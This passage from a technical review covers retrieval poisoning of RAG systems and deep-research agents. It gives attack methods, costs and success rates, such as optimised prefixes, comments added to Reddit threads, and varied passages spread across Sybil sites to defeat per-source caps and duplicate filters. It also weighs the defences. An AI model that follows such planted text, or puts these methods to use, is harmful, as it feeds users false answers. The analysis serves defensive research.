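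Among the models that rank by cosine, the more vulnerable ones tended to be *anisotropic*, meaning that their embeddings are concentrated in a narrow region, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. E5, which has this property (see the previous section), was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. The formula for the best mean cosine may explain why. If all queries lie close together, r is high and one passage can be close to many of them. But the genuine passages are also closer to the queries, so the formula alone doesn't show that the attacker gains.

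Both links are correlations across a handful of models that also differ in training data, architecture and size. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not vary one property while holding the others fixed, and they leave causation to later work. An operator who switches from dot product to cosine on this evidence might gain some protection, but can't count on it.

### Commercial models and attacks without the parameters

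GASLITE needs the model's parameters, which embedding services usually keep private. The attack that Chang and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 needs only the embeddings that such a service returns. It begins with 5,000 random prefixes of ten tokens, each placed before the attacker's message. It keeps the 1,000 that bring the text closest to the query, then draws 5,000 new prefixes, favouring tokens that appeared in the best ones. After 30 rounds, it returns the best prefix.

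One comparison tested eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions and answers, with one crafted passage inserted per query. The crafted passage reached the top five results for 100% of queries on seven models, including commercial ones from Voyage AI and Alibaba, and for 90% on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. All the reported rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that the comparison used few queries, so the gap between 90% and 100% means little. Larger, newer and commercial models offered no clear protection.

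An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses is in a weaker position, because success depends heavily on how well passages optimised against one model transfer to another. Passages that Chang and colleagues optimised against the other seven models had hit rates of only 0 to 30% on OpenAI's, while those optimised against OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight, itself included. Passages also transferred well within Alibaba's Qwen family. These results are far better for the attacker than the near-zero transfer in the older studies, and Qian's results also suggest better transfer.

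OpenAI's model was also more sensitive to the prefix's position than most of the others. A prefix that worked at the start of a text almost stopped working when Chang and colleagues moved it 20 tokens further in. When they scattered the prefix's tokens through the text, the hit rate fell to 6%, while five of the other models stayed at 80% or above. This sensitivity gives limited protection, because optimising the tokens for the end of the text brought the hit rate back up to 60%.

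In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) aimed instead to stop the system from answering. Without knowing the embedding model or the reader model, they added one "blocker" document per query, which led the system to decline, supposedly because it lacked the information or because an answer would be unsafe. An attacker with this aim doesn't have to get the system to give a false answer.

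### Size of the collection and strength of the competition

Chang and colleagues found no visible relation between the size of a collection and how often their crafted passages succeeded. They ran the attack on 11 collections of very different sizes, using 100 queries for each and one open embedding model. The hit rate at 5 was nearly perfect on both FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and SciDocs, which has about 26,000. MS MARCO, the largest collection with 8.8 million documents, and ArguAna, one of the smaller ones, were both harder, and the attack needed prefixes of around 15 tokens to get above 80%.

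They explain the differences by how well the genuine documents match the query. They measure this as the cosine similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document, which is the score a crafted document must beat to enter the top five. On NFCorpus, a small biomedical collection, this score averaged around 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

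This is compatible with Qian's finding that the hit rate fell as the collection grew, since adding passages to a collection can only raise the fifth-best score or leave it unchanged. Between different collections, the number of good answers to a query matters more than the total number of documents. A large collection with one relevant page on an obscure subject may be easier to attack on that subject than a small collection with twenty relevant pages.

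### Which settings of a RAG system matter

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied the rest of the system by testing all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two readers. They used a regression to estimate how much each choice shifted the results. The table gives these shifts in percentage points, relative to a system with BM25, the HotpotQA dataset, k = 2, one database and Llama 4 Scout as the reader. A dash means the factor was not among the five largest for that measure.

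| Change | Hit rate at k | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based retriever | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Embedding-based retriever (BGE) | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – |
| k = 3 | +4.2 | – |
| k = 5 | +9.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b as the reader | – | +16.9 |
| Second database, a clean copy | – | −4.4 |
| Second database also poisoned | – | +6.2 |

The graph-based retriever compares texts and also follows links between related documents. The reader had the largest effect on the attack success rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often and followed the crafted passages more often than Llama 4 Scout. The two database effects add up, so poisoning both copies raised the attack success rate by 1.8 points compared with a single poisoned database.

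BM25 did worst here, although Zhong and colleagues had found it immune. The results differ because the passages were crafted differently. Zhong and colleagues searched for tokens that shift an embedding, while Pereira and colleagues had a language model write paragraphs that open with the question and repeat its key terms, which raises their scores in keyword search. A retriever that withstands one kind of passage may be weak against another, so neither result shows that keyword search or vector search is safer in general.

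The shifts are averages over very different situations. Dataset and retriever interacted most strongly, with the two alternatives to BM25 giving much more protection on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA. Chunk size and overlap hardly mattered, but Pereira and colleagues compared only chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, either of which can hold a whole crafted paragraph. Chunks of a few dozen tokens could split one up. The experiment used 100 question pairs, one recipe for crafted passages and no reranker, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their exact size.

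### Known queries, free insertion and small collections

Attackers in these studies get the highest hit rates when they know the query, but they don't always need its exact wording. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the queries, the hit rate at 5 fell by less than 10 points on most datasets, and optimising against several paraphrases at once restored it. In a test with an email assistant that rewrote users' questions before searching, passages beginning with a copy of the original question reached the top five only 56% of the time in one task. Passages with an optimised prefix still reached it every time, though the test used only ten questions. Attackers still have to predict what people will ask about, and GASLITE's results for mixed subjects show that success drops quickly when they can't.

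Some of the tests also used small collections, with seven novels for OpenWebUI and about 58,000 documents for the comparison of commercial models. The GASLITE results on MS MARCO show that size alone doesn't stop an attack with white-box access. It is less certain how often Chang and colleagues' method would succeed against the commercial models in a collection with millions of documents and strong competition.

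The experiments place the crafted passages directly in the collection, with no moderator, spam filter or limit on new accounts to get past. An attacker has to get a certain number of documents accepted, however large the collection is, so percentages such as 0.0001% of the collection can make the attack look easier than it is. With one passage per query, covering 1,000 queries at Chang and colleagues' lowest price would cost $210 in calls to the embedding service and require 1,000 accepted documents. The operator's rules determine whether those can all come from one account or website.

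## What does a cap on results per source guarantee, and what counts as a source?

Without a limit per source, one account or website can supply every passage in the top-k if its passages score high enough. A cap of c passages per source limits each source to c places, however well an attacker has optimised the passages. The protection this gives depends on how many places the attacker needs and what the operator counts as a source.

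### From the ranked list to the capped list

Suppose a system shows five passages, with at most two from any one site. The eight best candidates, from highest score to lowest, come from sites A, A, A, B, A, C, B and D. The system then takes four steps.

1. It ranks the candidates by their similarity to the query.
2. It groups them by source, so A has four passages, B has two, and C and D have one each.
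3. It keeps the best two from each group, which drops A's third and fourth passages.
4. It merges what is left into one list, sorted by score, and takes the first five.

The result is A, A, B, C, B. The cap reduces site A from four of the five places to two, and the passages ranked sixth and seventh move up into the top five.

*How Grouping Works*, in Chroma's vector database documentation, describes the same sequence of grouping, merging and cutting to length. Its example search of research papers fetches 100 candidates, keeps the best two from each paper and returns 20 (Chroma, 2026).

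The refilling is easy to leave out. In *Grouping*, a lesson from Qdrant, which makes another vector database, the ten best hits are chunks of only three documents, so removing the duplicates after the search leaves three results. A short list is a security problem because a source that reaches the cap holds a larger share of it. If the system in the earlier example looked only at the first five candidates, the cap would leave A, A and B, and site A would hold two places of three instead of two of five.

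After a cap removes results, the system can replace them only with candidates it has already fetched. If one site has 100 crafted passages that outscore everything else and the pool holds 100 candidates, a cap of two leaves two results, both crafted. An operator can avoid this by fetching lower-ranked candidates whenever the capped list is too short or, as Qdrant recommends, by asking the database for a set number of sources from the start.

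### Caps in use

The best-known cap is in web search. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes a "site diversity system" that generally shows no more than two listings from the same site among the top results, though it may show more when they seem especially relevant to a search. Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results* suggests that this exception is probably for brand names, since someone who types "Amazon" probably wants several pages from Amazon.

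Some exception of this kind makes sense, because the best answers to a query can all be on one site. For example, the best results for a question about how long a passport renewal takes may be four pages from the government's help site. But an exception weakens the guarantee if an attacker can trigger it. A system that waived its cap for any site whose passages all scored very high would waive it for a site full of optimised passages. Google's guide does not give its criteria, so it is hard to say whether attackers could exploit Google's exception this way.

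Several vector databases have a built-in cap. Google Cloud calls its per-source cap *crowding*. No more than a chosen number of the k results may share the same "crowding attribute", a label that the operator stores with each item. The operator can set the limit separately for each query. OpenSearch's *Collapsing hybrid query results* describes a cap of one, which keeps only the highest-scoring document for each value of a field. Zilliz's *Grouping Search* also defaults to one result per group, but the operator can raise the number.

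The function in Qdrant's *Similarity Search* applies its overall limit to groups instead of passages, so a request for four groups of two can return up to eight passages. The groups arrive in order of their best passage, so software that joins them end to end will place a site's weaker second passage ahead of the best passages from other sites.

All these companies present the function as a way to get more varied results or fewer duplicates, and none describes it as a defence against attackers. This matters when an operator chooses which field to group by. The examples from Qdrant and Zilliz group by document ID, which stops chunks of one long document from filling the page. Grouping this way does nothing against someone who uploads five short documents, because each has its own ID.

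### How many places an attacker can hold

Let the attacker have S sources. Each can contribute at most c passages to the top-k, so together they contribute at most c × S, and never more than k:

$$\text{places held}\;\le\;\min(k,\;cS), \qquad \text{sources needed for } m \text{ places}\;=\;\left\lceil \frac{m}{c} \right\rceil$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With k = 10 and c = 2, one source holds at most two places, three sources can hold six, and five can hold all ten. The table gives the number of sources an attacker needs when the system shows ten results.

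| Cap | One place | A majority (six places) | All ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| c = 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These are minimums, because the passages also have to outscore the genuine ones. The attacker needs no more passages than before to take all ten places, but has to publish them from more sources.

This argument holds for any embedding model, any wording of the passages and any method the attacker uses to produce them. The same is not true of filters that inspect the text, such as the perplexity filter. With a cap of two, the attacker cannot get a third passage from one source into the results, however well optimised it is, and can hold more places only by raising S.

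With a lower cap, the attacker needs more sources, but the cap also removes more genuine passages. With c = 1, nine of the ten results for the passport question would have to come from sources other than the government site, even if those sources were poor.

### One crafted passage is enough to get in

The table's first column is 1 for every cap. A cap removes only a source's lower-ranked passages, so the best crafted passage on an attacker's own site always stays in the results, and if it ranked first before the cap, it still does. Because one crafted passage is enough for a hit, a cap can't lower the hit rate of an attacker who publishes on their own site.

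But a cap can raise a crafted passage's rank. Suppose the top ten includes four passages from the government site, and a crafted passage from another site ranks eleventh. A cap of two per source removes two of the government's passages, and the crafted one moves up to ninth.

The cap also applies to each query separately. If an attacker uses one account to plant one crafted passage for each of 1,000 queries, even a cap of one may not remove any of them. To stop this, an operator would have to set a separate limit on how many documents an account may add.

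A cap leaves room for genuine passages, which may contradict the crafted one. How much this helps is hard to predict, because the number of crafted passages the reader model sees is a poor guide to the damage they do. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this incidentally in *The RAG Paradox*. They gave the reader model, GPT-4o, the top five passages for medical exam questions and compared two kinds of crafted document, with five planted per question.

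Documents that opened with a copy of the question, as in PoisonedRAG, took all five places with each of four retrievers, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed within about a point of its usual 83 to 85%. Choi and colleagues designed documents to present the false answer as fact and dismiss the correct one as outdated. These took fewer places, 3.9 to 4.8 on average, but accuracy fell to between 37 and 52%.

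The results were similar for questions from Natural Questions. The copied-question documents filled nearly all five places and left accuracy at 33 to 35%, while the persuasive ones filled 3.7 to 4.6 places and left it at 15 to 17%. In both sets of questions, the wording of the documents mattered more than their number. But the persuasive documents always held most of the places, so the experiment didn't test how well one or two of them would do against three or four genuine passages, which is the situation a cap would create.

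### What should count as a source?

In a database, a source is a label attached to each passage, and the bound holds for any labels. S in the formula is the number of different labels an attacker's passages can carry, so how large it can get depends on what the operator chooses as the label.

Someone could register one domain, set up three subdomains and publish five pages on each. In a search with ten results and a cap of two per source, this person can take all ten places if each of the 15 pages counts as a source, up to six if each subdomain does, and up to two if the whole *registrable domain* does. The registrable domain is the part of a web address that a person can register, such as example.co.uk, and it includes every subdomain below it.

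Any definition of a source can count one party as several, which gives an attacker extra places in the results, or several parties as one, which takes places away from genuine writers.

| Unit | One party counts as several when it | Several parties count as one when |
|---|---|---|
| Page or document | publishes many pages | many people write on the same page |
| Subdomain | adds subdomains to its own domain | many people post on the same subdomain |
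| Registrable domain | registers several domains | a platform hosts many users |
| Author | invents names | unsigned texts all carry the same label |
| Uploader | opens several accounts | one account imports many people's documents |
| Owner | hides what it owns | one company owns many separate publications |

For the web, the registrable domain is a reasonable starting point for defining a source, since subdomains are free to create and domains usually cost money. It works badly for blog hosts, where each subdomain may belong to a different person. Google generally counts subdomains as part of the main domain but sometimes treats them as separate sites, which suggests that no fixed rule worked everywhere.

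Large platforms are the hardest case for a domain-based cap because all their users share the same limit. If a forum is limited to two results, two crafted posts that outrank the others push out every genuine post from that forum. Without the cap, some of those genuine posts might have appeared further down. The cap therefore protects other websites from the attacker but can leave the forum's honest users worse off.

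Inside a company's document store, what counts as a source is mostly a choice between author and uploader. The author's name is usually text in the document, and an attacker can write any name there. The uploader is safer, because the system records which account was logged in. Bulk imports are a problem for this method, though. If one administrator's account loaded the entire staff handbook, a cap of two per uploader would allow the handbook only two results per query.

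The bound requires each source to include everything that one party controls, and counting by owner comes closest to that. But a web address doesn't reveal who controls it. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Big Bird*, in a system for measuring online advertising, where one party can use many domains to exhaust a budget that all domains share.

Whichever unit the operator chooses, the attacker must not be able to set the label. In Qdrant's grouping function, a passage with several values in the chosen field can appear in several groups. The documentation shows a chunk that belongs to documents "a" and "b" appearing under both. An attacker who could edit that field might get two places for one passage, or avoid the cap altogether by giving every crafted passage a new label.

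### Publishing where the system already looks

So far, the attacker has had their own site or account. Many RAG systems also draw on platforms where anyone can publish, and they show users the sources behind each answer. Showing sources is meant to earn trust, but it also lets attackers see where to publish, which Choi and colleagues call the RAG paradox.

In their attack, the attacker first asks the system ordinary questions, notes which platforms appear among the sources, and collects the retrieved documents. A language model splits each question into its main phrases and examines how they appear in those documents, to work out what made them rank. It then writes new documents with the same features, which the attacker publishes on the same platforms. The attacker needs no access to the embedding model. GPT-4 rated the naturalness of the new documents at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5, compared with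 2.8 to 4.3 for the copied-question documents from earlier attacks.

In a pilot, Choi and colleagues posted a profile of an invented person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity used it in their answers. They then tested the two services on four kinds of question, choosing questions that both had answered correctly. The table shows, in percent, how often a crafted document appeared among the sources and how often the answers were still correct.

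| Subject | ChatGPT: crafted source shown | ChatGPT: still correct | Perplexity: crafted source shown | Perplexity: still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 75 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Rare species | 25 | 75 | 100 | 30 |
| Everyday questions | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Product reviews | 10 | 90 | 70 | 30 |

Each target was tested with only five or ten questions, and figures such as 75% can't come from five questions, so it is unclear how many answers each percentage is based on. Both services have also changed since 2025. The large differences are still plausible. ChatGPT was much easier to mislead about subjects with little other material online, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that a crafted passage succeeds where the genuine competition is weak.

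Choi and colleagues didn't test a cap, and they note that their offline system had no extra filtering. In the offline results, crafted documents held around four of the five places. If they had all come from one platform, a cap of one result per domain would have left them with a single place. But in this method the attacker targets every open platform that the system uses. Under a domain-based cap, pages on LinkedIn and Blogger count as two independent sources, and the attacker doesn't have to register a domain for either.

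### Adding text to a page that already ranks

An attacker can also get text into the results without adding a new result. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied an attack called Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), which adds a sentence or paragraph to an existing page, such as a comment on a Reddit thread or an edit to a Wikipedia article. The page already ranks for the queries the attacker is targeting, so the new text is retrieved with it. The number of results from the site stays the same, so a cap has no added result to remove.

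Their targets were *deep-research agents*, systems that break a user's question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that different searches on one topic keep returning the same pages, so the attacker has less need to predict them. They wrote 176 questions in 11 clusters, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract or where to find Mexican food near Austin, and tested them on three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used GPT-4o-mini as the language model and search results from Google.

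Eight platforms with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23% of the URLs the three systems retrieved. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 question clusters had a page from these platforms that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners.

Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results and left the real pages unchanged. Whenever the search itself returned a chosen page, their software added text recommending an invented product or business. In the main test, it altered one page per cluster, adding about 13 words to a search snippet that is normally about 25 words long. In a second test, which used the full text of Reddit threads, it added about 130 words to the end of up to three pages. The table gives the results in percent. "Exposed" means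 that the agent received the altered text, "cited" that its report cited the altered page, and "named" that the report mentioned the invented product or business.

| Test | System | Exposed | Cited | Named | Named, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| One page, snippet | STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| One page, snippet | OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
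| Three pages, full text | Co-STORM | 35.7 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| Three pages, full text | STORM | 75.6 | 41.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| Three pages, full text | OmniThink | 61.7 | 46.7 | 18.3 | 29.7 |

The abstract gives 38 to 51% as the share of reports that cited the altered text, but this range comes from the last column, which shows the share of exposed runs in which the report named the product. Across all runs, 34 to 61% of reports cited the altered page and 22 to 37% named the product. The abstract's other main figure, 30 to 53% for an attack on an entire subreddit, also comes from the last column, for the test with three altered threads.

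These lower figures are still high for a single added sentence. In the full-text test, the added words made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31% of the reports named the product.

Success varied widely by topic. Agents that received a recommendation for an invented roadside-assistance company named it in their reports in 45 to 100% of cases, depending on the system. For an invented cryptocurrency, the range was 0 to 30%. Attackers could hardly target questions about supplements for muscle growth or weight loss, because few user-written pages recurred for those questions.

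More specific questions about supplements were easier to reach. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of subreddits on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from posts in related communities through Co-STORM. The altered text reached the agent for 99 of them, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

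### Would a cap have made a difference?

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a per-source cap, but their results give some indication of how well one would work. When they altered three pages per cluster instead of one in the snippet test, the share of reports that named the product rose from 31 to 41% for Co-STORM, from 37 to 46% for STORM and from 22 to 33% for OmniThink. The share with one altered page was therefore between two-thirds and four-fifths of the share with three. A cap of one page per site would leave much of the effect in place if it kept an altered page.

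The agents may already have been working under a cap, because their results came from Google, which generally shows no more than two listings per site. The results delivered to the agents may not have followed this rule, and an agent that runs many searches can gather more than two pages from the same site. But if the rule did apply, it didn't prevent the attack.

Capping results per author instead of per site would help only if the system stored each comment as a separate passage labeled with its author. If the system treats a Reddit thread as one page, the whole thread gets one label, even though it has dozens of authors. Even with separate passages, a single comment from one account stays within any cap.

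Splitting pages into chunks gives some protection of a different kind, because the added text may land in a separate chunk, which then has to rank without help from the rest of the page. OmniThink does roughly this, cutting pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and picking the three most similar to each section of the report. Of the three systems, it named the product in the smallest share of exposed runs in both tests, though it still cited the altered page in most exposed runs.

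Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from records of the agents' own searches, while a real attacker would have to guess them from a public search engine. In the main test, the added words always appeared in the snippet, but a real search engine chooses which part of a page to show and may never show a comment far down a thread. There were also no moderators to delete the text. On the other hand, the full-text test put the addition at the very end of the thread, where it was most likely to be cut off, and real attackers could try to get their comment voted to the top.

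It is unclear how far the results apply to commercial products. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack Gemini Deep Research or OpenAI Deep Research without putting false text on the live web, so they only examined which pages the two products cited for the same 176 questions. User-written platforms accounted for 12.1% of Gemini's citations and 0.4% (3 of 748) of OpenAI's. OpenAI's product looks much less exposed by this measure, but a report can also draw on pages it doesn't cite.

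### Blocking user-written sites

If a cap can't separate an attacker's comment from the page around it, an operator can exclude the whole site, which amounts to a cap of zero for that source. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by removing all eight platforms from the search results. The attack can't work through a page the agent never receives, so the open question is what the reports lose without those platforms.

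The measured loss from blocking was small. The number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the number of citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. A language model graded the reports on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The abstract's statement that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports" is strong for a drop of 0.04 points in the average grade.

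The loss may be larger than these numbers show. Zhang and colleagues point out that the grades mainly reflect how well the language model writes, and that neither measure captures the loss of first-hand experience well. Someone who asks how to cancel an internet contract, for example, may learn more from other customers than from the provider. OmniThink would probably lose more than Co-STORM, because it retrieves only about six pages per question and nearly a quarter of them are user-written. Part of the loss might be avoidable. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so the experiment tested blocking without the refilling step that a cap normally includes.

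A list of blocked sites is also never complete. The Xfinity customer forum, which the agents cite in several of the paper's example reports, is open to the public and isn't one of the eight platforms. An attacker who finds Reddit blocked could post on the Xfinity forum instead, or break into a site that isn't blocked.

Zhang and colleagues considered filters that inspect each text as a gentler alternative. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would have discarded more genuine posts than altered ones, because snippets with the added sentence were slightly more predictable to a language model than untouched ones. They also calculated that having a second language model check every user-written snippet would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, or 33 to 61% if it checked all the retrieved pages. They didn't measure how many altered snippets such a check would catch.

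## How does spreading content across several sources defeat a cap?

A cap limits how many places each source can take, but not how many sources one party can run. Sources that look independent but belong to the same party are *Sybil sources*. Under a cap of two, an attacker who wants six of ten places needs three such sources. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how hard new sources are to set up and whether the operator can tell that the three belong together.

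### Why a limit per identity only sets a price

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, where several computers keep copies of the same data so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. The protection fails if one machine poses as several. A computer that knows the others only through their messages can't tell how many machines are behind the identities it sees.

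The system can, however, set each identity a task that uses up computation or storage, and accept only those that finish. Douceur's first result is that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest admitted participant can present at least ρ identities, because the attacker can finish any task ρ times over if the weakest participant can finish it once. A harder task lowers ρ but also shuts out honest participants with few resources.

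The second result is that if the system tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can reuse the same resources to pass as often as they like. A puzzle at sign-up has this weakness, but a yearly fee for each account doesn't, because the attacker has to keep paying for all of them.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a system accepts any newcomer that q existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls q members can admit any number of others. An operator who trusts a new website because established sites link to it is relying on a similar rule.

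Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can reliably keep identities distinct in a large system. He names ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, as an authority that some systems implicitly rely on. But a cap would need the domain system to stop one party from holding several names, and it only stops two parties from holding the same name.

### What the extra sources cost

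Let s be the cost of one source that the system will search, and w the cost of one passage that ranks high enough. An attacker who wants m places for each of Q queries, under a cap of c, pays about

$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{m}{c}\right\rceil s+mQ\,w$$

The number of sources doesn't grow with the number of queries, because a cap applies to each query separately.

If a search returns ten results with a cap of two per source, an attacker who wants six places for each of 1,000 queries needs three sources and 6,000 passages. At $0.21 per passage, the lowest price Chang and colleagues reported for optimising one, the text costs $1,260. The three sources would cost as much as the text only if each cost $420. For an attacker with a single target query, the text costs $1.26 and the sources account for most of the total cost. A cap therefore deters an attacker with one target query more than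 an attacker with a thousand.

The price s covers more than registering a domain. The site also needs hosting and enough plausible content for a search engine to index it, which can take time. In a company's document store, a new source may be an employee account, and an outsider can get one only by stealing it or being hired. The operator's rules for admitting sources largely determine s, and the cap multiplies it.

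### How a cap can let crafted passages in

A cap also changes which passages the attacker has to outrank. Suppose a company's product manual answers a question best, and its pages hold ranks 1 to 5. Three attacker sites hold ranks 6 to 8 with one crafted passage each. The system shows five results and fills any places the cap empties with the next-ranked passages.

| Cap per source | Manual pages shown | Crafted passages shown | Other passages shown |
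|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Without a cap, no crafted passage gets in. With a cap of two, crafted passages take three of the five places.

Spreading crafted passages across several sources works because the cap lowers the score they have to beat. Say the manual's fifth-ranked page has a cosine of 0.80 with the query, and the best genuine page outside the manual has 0.60. Without a cap, a crafted passage has to score above 0.80 to enter the top five. With a cap of two, the manual fills only two places, and crafted passages scoring 0.61 can take the other three. The attack is easiest on questions where one source is much better than the rest. Such questions are common in technical support, law and public administration.

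Refilling does harm here, because a system that left the emptied places blank would show only two pages of the manual. But, as the previous section showed, a shorter list helps an attacker who holds the top ranks with one site. A minimum score for refills would stop weak crafted passages, though a well-optimised one could score just below the manual and still get in.

An operator that knows in advance which source to trust can exempt that source from the cap by name. An attacker can't get this exemption by optimising text. Exempting a source works for a company's own manual, but an operator searching the open web seldom knows the best source for every question.

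### Six passages that don't look alike

An attacker with several sources can publish the same passage on all of them. This takes the least effort, but an operator can easily detect it. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested passages that make the same false claim in different words.

The researchers started with 3,145 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two documents. For each question, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote a group of six passages, each about 100 words long, supporting the same wrong answer. A larger model (Qwen2.5-72B) checked each group and rejected it if three or more passages supported only the correct answer. This left 2,982 groups. Generating the text took 48 hours of GPU time, or about a minute per group.

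Lee and Kim measured how alike two passages were by their *token Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two passages with 60 distinct words each, 29 of them shared, score 29/91 ≈ 0.32, which was the average within the groups. No pair exceeded 0.60. For comparison, they also made groups of six near-identical copies for 500 of the questions.

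The table shows the percentage of groups each filter caught on those 500 questions. The last column gives the false positives, which are pairs of genuine passages on the same topic that the filter flagged.

| Filter | Copies caught | Varied passages caught | Genuine pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100 | 0 | not reported |
| Embedding cosine of at least 0.90 | 100 | 98.6 | 12.1 |
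| Embedding cosine of at least 0.95 | 100 | 85.8 | 1.8 |
| Embedding cosine of at least 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The result for word overlap is zero partly because an earlier selection step had already applied a limit of 0.60. A stricter filter might have caught some groups, but how much genuine text it would also have removed is unknown.

Embedding similarity did better than the abstract suggests. Going from catching 2% of the groups to catching 85.8% raises false positives ninefold, from 0.2% to 1.8%. Catching nearly all the remaining 14.2% raises them from 1.8% to 12.1%. The abstract mistakenly gives the ninefold rise as the result of catching "the residual 14.2%".

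Ten results form 45 pairs, so if all ten are genuine and on one topic, even a rate of 1.8% per pair means the filter would wrongly flag about 0.8 pairs per query. At 12.1%, it would flag more than five.

### What the varied wording does to the answer

Lee and Kim then tested how the reader model responds when some passages support the correct answer and others support the attacker's. In this test, called *Forced Exposure*, they assembled ten passages by hand: six crafted ones, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. They sorted the responses into four groups: the correct answer, the attacker's answer, declining to answer (*abstention*) and any other answer (*drift*). The results for Qwen2.5-72B on the 500 questions are in percent.

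| Outcome | Six copies | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0 | 22.8 |
| Abstention | 38.2 | 30.8 |
| Drift | 41.4 | 27.2 |

Varied wording raised the share of answers that the attacker wanted by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4). Lee and Kim attribute this to varied passages looking like independent evidence. But the share of correct answers was also slightly higher with varied passages, so the wording changed how the reader failed more than how often it failed. An attacker who only wants to prevent correct answers, as in Shafran and colleagues' "blocker" attack, would do just as well with copies.

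Six copies of one false claim led to some third answer 41% of the time, which is strange. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it requires an exact match after minor clean-up and so counts a longer phrasing of the attacker's answer as drift. The labels may also be a problem. In about a third of the groups from an early selection stage, Lee and Kim later changed the recorded target to the answer that the passages mostly supported. They also checked 100 of the released groups by hand and found that 76 met their strict standard and 92 met a looser one. The direction of the effect is credible, but the 5.7-fold difference between 4.0% and 22.8% comes from one reader, one mix of passages and the most extreme form of copying.

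When a model abstains, the user knows to look elsewhere, but when it drifts, the user gets a wrong answer without warning. Two models can have the same attack success rate and still fail in different ways. On the full set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B and gpt-oss-120b both gave the attacker's answer about 21% of the time under Forced Exposure. Qwen abstained on 36% of questions and drifted on 24%, while gpt-oss abstained on 20% and drifted on 41%. Some of gpt-oss's drift came from a limit on output length, which cut off 14 to 23% of its answers.

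Lee and Kim stress that readers abstained or drifted on 47 to 66% of questions in a second, more realistic test, where the passages went through a reranker. The same readers abstained or drifted on 52 to 71% of questions even without any crafted passages. The attack lowered this combined share for every reader because some questions that would have ended in abstention ended in the attacker's answer instead. The attacker's share of answers rose from around 1% to between 15 and 22%, and the share of correct answers fell by 9 to 16 points.

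In that second test, Lee and Kim placed the six crafted passages directly in the candidate pool, and a cross-encoder reranker then picked ten results. On average, it picked 3.75 of the six, and it picked at least one for 92% of questions. The test did not measure whether the crafted passages would have reached the pool by themselves, because they skipped the first search over 21 million Wikipedia passages.

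Lee and Kim also didn't test a per-source cap, so applying their result to caps is an inference. If all six passages came from one site, a cap of two would leave at most two of them. If two came from each of three sites, the same cap would remove none, and if each came from a different site, neither would a cap of one. The benchmark suggests that an attacker who uses several sources would also benefit from varying the text, both to get past a word-overlap filter and to make the reader more likely to repeat the claim. The reader received no site names, so we don't know whether different names would make the passages more convincing.

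### Near-duplicate filters

A patient attacker can go further than rewording. Lee and Kim's passages differed in vocabulary, but nothing in the procedure pushed their embeddings apart. One might think that passages close to the same query must be close to each other, so that an embedding filter would catch them anyway. The geometry leaves a lot of room. If m passages each have a cosine of t with the query, their average cosine with each other can be as low as

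$$t^2-\frac{1-t^2}{m-1}$$

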